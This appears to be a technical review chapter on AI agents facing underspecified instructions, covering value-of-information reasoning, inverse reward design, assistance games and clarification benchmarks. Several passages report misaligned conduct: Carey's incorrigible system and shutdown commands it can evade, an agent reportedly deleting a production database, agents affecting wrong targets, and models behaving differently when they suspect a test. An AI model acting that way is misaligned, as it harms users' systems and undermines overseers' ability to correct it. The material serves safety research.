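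Suppose half of all users want surname order and half want date order. Those who want surname order think it obvious and don't mention it 70% of the time, while those who want date order don't mention it 30% of the time. A request that doesn't mention the order is therefore evidence for surname order, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7.

The residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about the task after the agent has read the instruction. Its usual measure is the conditional entropy

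$$H(Z \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_z p(z \mid x) \log_2 p(z \mid x),$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The inner sum, with its minus sign, gives the uncertainty left by one particular instruction, and the outer sum averages over instructions. In the example, the bare request reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88.

A perfect task label reduces the entropy of the agent's belief about the task to zero. An empty prompt is equally likely under every task, so it leaves the agent with its prior, which is all the cheetah has when it starts to run. The partly masked rules in XLand 2.0 cover much of the range in between. Instructions cannot increase the entropy on average, but a single surprising instruction can. If an agent is 90% sure of one reading and then sees a word that is nine times as likely under the other, its belief moves to 50–50 and the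 entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1.

In XLand, software writes the descriptions, so the designers know exactly how likely each description is for each task. No one knows these probabilities for English requests, so an agent needs a model of how people write them. The number of possible tasks can also be very large. In the *AssistanceZero* (2025) environment, an assistant has to infer its user's goal from about $10^{400}$ possibilities. If they were all equally likely, the prior would have more than 1,300 bits of uncertainty.

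Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, approximate the posterior with a handful of guesses. In their question-answering experiments, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities. The researchers use these scores instead of the probabilities that the model assigns to the words themselves, which they note are sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and text length. The weakness of a short list is that an interpretation missing from it has probability zero until the model proposes it.

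### What an answer is worth

Entropy measures how much the agent doesn't know, regardless of whether it matters. Suppose an instruction leaves eight equally likely names for an output file, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A guess succeeds one time in eight if the grader requires one particular name, but it always succeeds if the grader accepts all eight, and then there is no point in asking which to use. A name that never affects the reward is not a task variable and does not belong in $z$. But an agent can't tell which differences affect the reward just by counting the possible readings of an instruction.

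To find the value of a question, we compare the agent's expected reward with and without the answer. In the earlier example, the two readings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and asking a question that reveals the right reading reduces the reward by 0.05. An agent that guesses chooses the more likely reading and has an expected reward of 0.70. An agent that asks always succeeds and receives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it should ask. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, guessing has an expected reward of 0.97 and asking still gives 0.95, so the agent should guess. The two options are equally good when the more likely reading has a probability of 0.95.

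Whether the agent should ask also depends on the stakes. If success is worth 10 and asking still reduces the reward by 0.05, then with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, guessing earns 9.70 on average and asking earns 9.95, so the agent should now ask even though its uncertainty is the same.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general rule to language-model agents and trace it to work in decision theory from the 1960s by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Howard. Let $b(z)$ be the agent's current belief and $U(z,a)$ the value of action $a$ when the task is $z$. The best the agent can do without asking is

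$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_z b(z)\, U(z,a).$$

A question $q$ may bring any of several answers $y$, each of which would change the belief to $b_y$. The value of the question is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. If several questions pass the test, it picks the one with the largest surplus.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the user misunderstands questions so often that the answer is right only 60% of the time. If the answer is "surname", the probability of surname order rises from 0.70 to 0.78. If it is "date", the probability falls to 0.61, so the agent should still choose surname order. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though it reduces the entropy by 0.02 bits. If the user were right 90% of the time, the agent would follow the answer and succeed 90% of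 the time. The question would then be worth 0.20, four times the penalty for asking it.

Agents that always choose the question that reduces entropy the most can ask too many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximizing information gain is a special case of the value rule, in which the agent is rewarded for being certain instead of for doing the task well. In one of their experiments, an agent that maximized information gain asked up to nine questions per request, but its answers were no better than those of an agent that weighed the value of its questions and asked fewer than six.

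Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also restate a well-known proof that free information never lowers the expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, that it predicts the answers with the right probabilities, and that asking changes only what the agent knows.

These conditions can fail in practice. Dong and colleagues asked language models to state their own probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. Their method usually matched or beat the alternatives. But in a guessing game where each question lowered the score by 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs should do at least as well as one that never asks, because it can also choose not to ask. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much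 its questions would help.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent that asks a pointless question because of how it learns. The agent has to learn which of two reward functions is correct, and it can ask a mother, who always gives the same answer. An agent that takes this into account goes straight to its target and earns 9.9. The standard agent counts only an answer it has received, so it makes a detour to hear one it could have predicted and earns 9.5.

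The rule is a simplification because it compares acting immediately with asking only one question. Two questions can be useful together even if neither is useful alone, as when each reveals half of a password. Acting can also provide information if the user can correct mistakes. Suppose our agent guesses surname order and is wrong 30% of the time. Each time it is wrong, the user corrects it, which reduces the reward by 0.10, and the agent does the job again. The expected reward is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.97, which is better than the 0.95 from asking first. The result would be different for an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files. The calculation also doesn't apply to the coding agents of Luo and colleagues, whose first submission is final.

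People follow the value rule only in part. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask a question when told, for example, to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a 100-point scale, ratings were about 20 points higher with two options than with one, but no higher with three than with two. If the options are equally likely, a guess fails half the time with two and two thirds of the time with three, so the third option should make asking more valuable. Ratings were about 4 points higher when the possible mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. Participants seem to have treated any doubt as a reason to ask and adjusted only slightly for the stakes.

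### Prior knowledge, inspection and questions

A language-model agent can reduce its uncertainty by using what it learned in pretraining, by inspecting its environment, or by asking someone. If each source is independent of the others once the task is fixed, their evidence multiplies:

$$p(z \mid x, o, y) \propto p(z)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(o \mid z)\, p(y \mid z),$$

where $o$ is what the agent has seen in the environment and $y$ is the user's answer. A meta-RL agent that observes its reward $r$ has a further factor, $p(r \mid z)$. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a model that learns to play games combines evidence in this way, inferring the rules jointly from its own play and from what others tell it.

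Pretraining supplies the prior and much of the likelihood. A model pretrained on many programs has learned that people usually want names in alphabetical order and that a certain kind of error message usually has a certain cause. Agents trained with reward also acquire a prior. For instance, the agents of Wang and colleagues learned whether the arms of their bandits were linked. But that prior describes the agents' training tasks, while the one from pretraining describes what people have written about, and the two may differ. Prior knowledge takes no extra steps to use, but it cannot reveal that a particular user wants something unusual.

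An agent can learn about the particular case by inspecting its environment. If every other list in the program sorts by date, the user is more likely to want the customers sorted by date too. The value rule applies to opening a file just as it does to asking a question, except that opening a file uses the agent's steps instead of the user's time. Inspection and learning from reward both require the agent to act and observe the result, but a file can reveal much more at once than a pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit. The agent can't discover a preference by inspection if it exists only in the user's head.

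An agent can learn that preference by asking the user, if the user is available and knows the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) argues that a robot should consider how well people can answer when choosing its questions, and stop when the expected value of another question no longer outweighs the burden of asking it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that people teaching a robot attend to some aspects of the task and neglect others, and proposes that the robot ask about the neglected ones.

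The user's answer describes the goal, while the reward is evidence about the grading rule. An agent that is rewarded for passing hidden tests might get a clear answer from the user and still fail, because the user has never seen the tests.

However, a reward of 0 could mean either that the agent chose the wrong reading or that its code had a bug. Suppose the agent tries surname order, which has a probability of 0.7, and would write correct code 60% of the time if that reading were right. If it scores 0, the probability of surname order falls to 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.48. The agent has used a whole attempt, and the two readings are now almost equally likely. Asking a question would have settled which reading was right, though it would not have helped the agent write the code.

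### Even a reward function is only evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the uncertainty would remain even if the user wrote a precise objective instead of a sentence, because people who write reward functions have particular situations in mind and can't foresee all the others. They propose that a robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants.

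In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects the robot to encounter only dirt, grass and targets, so she never considers lava. When the robot reaches lava, her reward function gives no sensible value for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive in.

The researchers write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Alice's true weights are $w^*$ and the weights she writes down are $\tilde{w}$. The robot assumes that she chose $\tilde{w}$ because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde{M}$ she had in mind:

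$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\, w^{*\top} \phi(\xi) \,]\big), \qquad \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}).$$

Here $\xi$ is a path a robot would take in the training environment if it followed Alice's written weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along the path. The bracketed expression is therefore how much Alice would truly like the resulting behaviour. The number $\beta$ reflects how good the robot believes she is at designing rewards. This formula is a likelihood like $p(x \mid z)$, with a reward function in place of the instruction, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over what she wants.

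The posterior is narrow only where Alice tested her design. Raising the penalty for grass would have changed the robot's path in training, so the penalty she chose is informative. The training environment had no lava, so any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour, and the robot's belief about lava remains the same as its prior.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty, and maximizing expected reward does not ensure that it will. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 1 point, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut, just as it would if it knew the lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have their robot choose the path whose lowest reward under any plausible reward function is highest. In tests on maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered lava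 less often than one that took the written reward literally.

If the robot could ask, maximizing expected reward would require it to account for its uncertainty. Once it had the answer, it would cross for 11 points in the good case and take the detour for 0 in the bad case, an average of 5.5. Asking would therefore raise its expected reward by 4.5 points, from the 1 point it expects without an answer.

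The method assumes that the robot's candidate rewards include something close to the true one, and that the robot knows which situations Alice had in mind and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, which reward functions she was choosing from. Its model of her mistakes is also simple, and the researchers acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors. Merker and colleagues' point about neglected aspects gives a reason to expect such errors, since people tend to forget the same kind of thing repeatedly. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to overcoming this.

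The same argument applies to written instructions. A user who tells an agent to delete old log files may be thinking of a personal folder. The instruction is good evidence of what the user wants done in that folder, but weak evidence of what they would want done on a shared server where auditors need the logs.

### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the person writes a reward function once and the robot interprets it. An assistance game extends this to a continuing interaction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Because the robot receives the same reward as the human, it has an incentive to learn $\theta$.

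The researchers prove that the best joint behaviour is the solution to a single POMDP whose hidden state includes the human's goal. This POMDP resembles the one in meta-RL, but the robot gets its evidence from the human's actions. Its policy takes in the history of states and actions but not past rewards, so in this respect the robot is more like a language-model agent than like RL².

One of their examples shows why people may choose their actions, or their words, to be informative. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that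 the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, losing 0.02, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The robot has to know that the human is teaching. If the human chooses one of each item and the robot assumes that the human is only maximizing the value of the two items, it will infer that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. If it knows that the human is choosing with the robot in mind, it will infer a range from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. What the robot learns from one action depends on everything the human would have done under other goals, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of assistance games. The same is true of instructions, so how much "sort the list" reveals depends on what people who wanted another order would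 have written.

The 2016 proof assumes that the two players agree on their policies in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a more efficient way to solve such games and relaxed another assumption, that the human acts optimally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies a further premise of the standard game, that all outcomes can be ranked for the human on a single numerical scale. If a user has no settled preference between two results, there is no value of $\theta$ for the agent to discover.

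A more serious objection concerns the robot's model of the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) points out that if none of the robot's candidate preferences makes an order sensible, the robot will not obey it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that can learn everything about $\theta$ and still do harm. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the system calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then always prefers the risky action, even when it knows that $\theta$ is 1 and the true value is −50. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human tells the system.

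Carey's example shows a limit of the whole Bayesian approach. More evidence corrects a wrong belief only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly, and asking the user doesn't help if the agent misreads every answer. Carey argues for safeguards that depend on fewer assumptions, such as a hard-coded response to a shutdown command. Such a response restores a positive expected reward in one version of the game, but fails in versions where the system can avoid the states in which the command works. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains assistants to increase a person's ability to affect what happens, so the assistant doesn't need a model of what the person wants.

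These objections apply to guarantees about what the agent will do, not to the basic point. An agent that treats its instruction as complete also relies on a model of the user, in which the user never leaves anything out.

### When the description is complete but the agent cannot fully read it

So far, the uncertainty has come from what the instruction leaves out. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent can face a similar problem even when its observations leave nothing out. Its example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can follow a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After training on a limited number of zoos, the robot can read all their maps perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in each of them.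 But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

The map determines where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read the map. Many ways of reading maps fit the zoos it has seen, and they disagree about new ones. Ghosh and colleagues express this with a posterior $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ over the environments $\mathcal{M}$ that are consistent with the training data $\mathcal{D}$. They define the epistemic POMDP as a problem in which each episode begins by drawing an environment from this posterior without telling the agent which one it is. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time:

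$$J_{\mathrm{POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[ J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \big].$$

When an agent is given an instruction, its remaining uncertainty about the task comes from limited training. This uncertainty affects the agent's decision in the same way as in classic meta-RL, where the designer withholds the task.

The researchers demonstrated the effect with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed label for each picture. When that label was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it for the rest of the episode. Another agent, which crossed off each wrong label and tried the next most likely one, performed equally well in training but better on new pictures.

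If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent that tries them in that order and crosses off the wrong ones makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent that keeps repeating its first choice makes 20 wrong guesses when that choice is wrong, for an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8. The best an agent without memory can do is guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it then makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

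Whether this applies to an agent with a clear instruction depends on how far the training tasks leave the instruction's meaning open. If the robot trained in enough zoos, it would learn to read maps, and the problem would disappear. A language model has been trained on so much English that it probably interprets ordinary bug reports well, but is less reliable with requests that depend on an organization's private conventions. The effect could be stronger for invented codes, such as the goal and rule vectors that Nikulin and colleagues gave their agent.

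The argument has other conditions. The equality above holds only if the prior is correct, meaning that the true environment is drawn from it. The uncertainty also doesn't matter if one policy is best in every environment that remains possible. Being best in nearly all of them isn't enough, because an action that earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01 is the best choice 99% of the time but loses about 1 on average. Finally, ruling out wrong guesses helps only if the agent gets another try. With a single guess, the best policy is to give the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. A coding agent can learn from many error messages but has only one final submission.

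Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing with a combined policy. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP clearly outperformed a standard algorithm on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. This supports the claim that ignoring uncertainty harms generalization. It is weaker evidence for in-context inference, because the combined policy chooses its actions using only the current observation.

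They also prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is one example, since following the map is better in every training zoo. Asking a question in the sorting task is another. An agent that knew the right order would earn 1 by acting immediately and only 0.95 by asking, whichever order was right, but asking is the best choice for an agent that is only 70% sure. An agent that learns to solve each training task as though it already knew the answer therefore has no reason to learn to ask.

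## Instructions that leave out what the agent needs

An instruction is underspecified when it fits several tasks that call for different behaviour. For example, a request to sort a list of customers is underspecified only if sorting by surname and sorting by date would earn different rewards.

Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on whether it leaves open what the agent should do, not on how exact it sounds. "Fix whatever broke last night" is vague, but it picks out one task in a project where only one thing broke. "Round every price to two decimal places" sounds exact, but it doesn't settle whether 2.125 becomes 2.13, as most people learn at school, or 2.12, as Python's built-in function returns. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly calls a request underspecified if the request and its context together do not determine which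 actions the user wants. The same sentence can therefore be complete in one project and incomplete in another. *CONTRA* (2026) applies the idea to questions. It generates programs based on different answers to a possible question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently.

Some researchers call a request "ambiguous" if it has several readings and "underspecified" only if information is missing. The definition used here covers both, but the difference affects detection. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that competing readings are visible in the request itself, while nothing in the request shows that information is missing.

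An agent can also fail because a task is hard, so researchers separate the two causes by giving the same agent the same task with and without the missing information. If it succeeds 60% of the time with the information and 35% without it, the omission accounts for 25 percentage points of the 65% failure rate and the task's difficulty for the other 40.

Some missing facts are easy to look up. If an instruction doesn't name the configuration file but the project has only one, the agent can tell which file is meant. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a developer whose coding agents ask questions that the tests or the issue history already answer. But a project shows how the software works now, and the user may want it to work differently. The instructions to the agent in *SWE-Clar* (2026) therefore describe existing behaviour as evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants.

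### GitHub issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) started with the 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had already checked for enough information. It used GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it from the summary.

On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original issue, and half of the summaries kept no more than 3% of the specific names in it. Real underspecified issues tend to contain more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the bug. The summaries are therefore a severe test, although some real issues are just as vague.

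The experiment compares three settings. In the Full setting, the agent receives the original issue. In the Hidden setting, it receives the summary and cannot ask questions. In the Interaction setting, it receives the summary and can question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that has the original issue and answers only from the information it has. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated user is also told which files need to change, while the agent in the Full setting is not.

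In the first experiment, the prompt required the agent to ask questions, because the models rarely did so otherwise. All six models solved significantly more issues with a user to ask than without one, by up to 74% in relative terms, but still significantly fewer than with the full issue. With a user to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full-setting success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The paper gives Sonnet 4's absolute success rate with a user as 41.8% in one place, but its numbers elsewhere imply about 62%.

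A second experiment tested whether the models noticed that information was missing. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. An agent that never asked would make the right choice half the time.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
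|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Sonnet 4 did so for 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full issues. With the neutral prompt, it asked questions for 56% of the summaries. Llama, when strongly encouraged, asked questions in nearly every case, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, although it was one of the two best models at programming in the group.

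These figures include only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code first and asks later is counted as having missed the gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Sonnet models asked good questions by exploring first, so their measure of detection may penalize a sensible habit.

The researchers judged the questions by turning the agent's information before and after the answers into vectors and measuring the distance between them. By this measure, Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder (0.171 against 0.179) but asked four questions on average instead of six. Llama gained only 0.101, partly because it asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know.

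A large gain in information did not always lead to more solved issues. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers conclude that models differ in how well they use the answers. Sonnet could also just be better at programming, which explains the data at least as well, because each model recovered about the same share of the performance it had in the Full setting.

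Qwen's behavior after learning which files to change is clearer evidence of a failure to use answers. It often searched the code again for what the user had just told it, and it solved slightly fewer issues with this information (52%) than without it (55%). Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with it and 38% without. However, the models chose when to ask for file locations, so the issues in the two groups may differ in difficulty.

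The newest models in *Ambig-SWE* date from mid-2025, and its success rates and rankings are too old to describe current models.

### Training a model to ask better questions

An agent that can ask only a few questions needs to know which answers would help most. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) read reviewers' notes on 112 highly underspecified issues and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions.

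GPT-5 then rewrote each complete issue from SWE-bench Verified three times, leaving out a different random selection of categories each time. An agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, attempted 700 of the rewrites without asking anything. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributed. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ categories and $v(S)$ the predicted success rate when only the categories in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of category $i$ is

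$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the improvement from adding category $i$ to the information in $S$, and the fraction averages this improvement over every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose there are only two categories, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither, 40% with error messages alone, 30% with implementation details alone, and 44% with both. Error messages add 20 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, so their value is 17. The value of implementation details is 7. The two values add up to the whole 24-point improvement.

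The researchers trained three kinds of statistical model to predict success from the categories present, then averaged each category's absolute Shapley values across issues and models. Error information had the highest average (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour was lower (0.057). A stack trace, which shows where a program crashed, can lead an agent directly to the faulty code, but an agent given a description of the correct output still has to find the cause.

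The order is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Absolute values show how strongly a category affects the prediction, but not in which direction. *RealSWE* (2026), which tested newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, leads to different advice, that users should describe the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a feature.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that helps most, but their evidence is inconsistent. They write that expected behaviour is missing from 65% of underspecified issues and error information from 33%, but their table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most damaging.

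A question is useful only if the user can answer it. The researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues, and counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be requests for something concrete, such as a stack trace, a Python version or a ten-line script that shows the bug, while unanswerable ones were more often about the program's internal workings. This measure misses some answerable questions, because a real user can run a command and report the result even if the original issue didn't include it.

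They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to write questions. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 more issues with reinforcement learning. Its reward was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\big).$$

The first term is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. The second penalizes questions that resemble each other or those for other issues. The third is the share that the original issue answers. The fourth gives each question a weight based on the Shapley value of its category, from 0.340 for error information to 0.065 for external references. If the shortened issue already answers more than half of the questions, the model gets nothing for the later terms. Without this rule, it could earn points on the third term by asking such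 questions.

Measuring the coding agent's success would require a complete coding run for every set of questions, so the reward instead uses question scores from another language model that can see the original issue. Humplik and colleagues also trained with information that their agent lacked at test time.

On 250 shortened issues, the Seed agent achieved the following results with questions from different models:

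| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the original issue | 0 | 41.6% |

Shortening the issues reduced success, and CLARITI recovered three quarters of the loss. It resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so the important difference between them is the number of questions they asked. About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

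Training without the answerability term reduced success to 24.4%, barely above the result with no questions. The researchers think that unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with useless text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were about as answerable by their measure, yet raised success to 29.6%. Without the relevance term, success was 32.0%.

CLARITI writes all its questions before anyone has looked at the code, and a separate agent does the programming. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to ask useful questions, but not that a coding agent can learn when to interrupt its own work. GPT-5 is several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show whether such training would still help a current model.

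### Removing information from long tasks

Asking a question is more disruptive when an agent is supposed to work alone for a long time, because the person it asks is doing something else. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 underspecified versions of tasks from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), SWE-bench Pro (software problems) and MCP-Atlas (use of many different tools).

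A language model first picks out pieces of information in the complete instruction. Each piece belongs to the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. The model scores how badly the task would go wrong if the agent used the wrong value (criticality) and how easily the agent could recover the right one (guessability), with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The priority for removal is

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

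The required name of an output file might have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, which gives it a priority of 1. The name of an input file is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5. In one payroll task, the pipeline deletes the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings but keeps the names of the input files and the columns of the output.

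Agents then attempt each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues call the omission outcome-critical if the agents never succeed, divergent if results vary between attempts, and benign if the agents reliably infer the missing information. A judge model discards cases in which the shortened instruction describes a different but complete task. For example, deleting the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18–34" leaves a clear request to find all users, which an agent has no reason to question.

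This classification depends on which agents attempt the tasks, since a gap that is critical for one model can be manageable for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical SWE-bench Pro tasks without asking any questions, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

The main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of three attempts, averaged here over the models. Removing information lowered success on MCP-Atlas from 96% to 44%, and a tool for asking a simulated user questions raised it to 73%. On SWE-bench Pro, success fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79% with the tool. On TheAgentCompany, it fell from 66% to 30% and rose to only 37% with the tool. The researchers deliberately included many damaging omissions, so these drops don't show how much a typical omission matters.

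On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 32 points higher when they had access to the user, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

The prompt in these experiments told the agents that their output would be "checked by an auto-grader looking for exact answers", that the task might lack critical information, and that they should ask for any missing details. The last two statements clearly encourage questions. The first may also make an agent more willing to ask, because it describes part of the grading rule.

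Suppose an agent puts the probability of its preferred reading at 0.92, and asking reduces the reward by 0.05. If the user would still get half the value from the wrong version, guessing is worth 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96 and asking is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the agent should guess. If a grader gives nothing for the wrong version, guessing is worth only 0.92, so the agent should ask, even though the user's wishes are the same. Mentioning a grader might also lead a model to guess instead of asking, if the model concluded that it was in a test and no real person was waiting to answer.

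*LHAW* did not test its prompt without the sentence about the grader, so the effect of that sentence is unknown. Another of its experiments shows that small additions to the prompt can have large effects. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks when the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The share of intermediate goals Sonnet met rose by 26 points with the supervisor and 17 with the executive. The rates of asking in *LHAW* therefore describe agents that have been told to expect missing information, and ordinary prompts would probably produce fewer questions. The models it tested are also at least a generation behind the newest ones.

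### Wrong targets and possible damage

In the tasks described so far, a wrong guess usually wastes an attempt, but when an agent controls live systems, a wrong guess can also destroy something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS.

Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of DevOps tasks (building, releasing and running software), such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same within a family.

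After each run, a program checks what changed and records whether the agent performed the intended action, affected the wrong object, or did more than necessary. For example, an agent that force-deletes the right branch along with several others has completed the task but done more than necessary. A run is a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and did nothing wrong.

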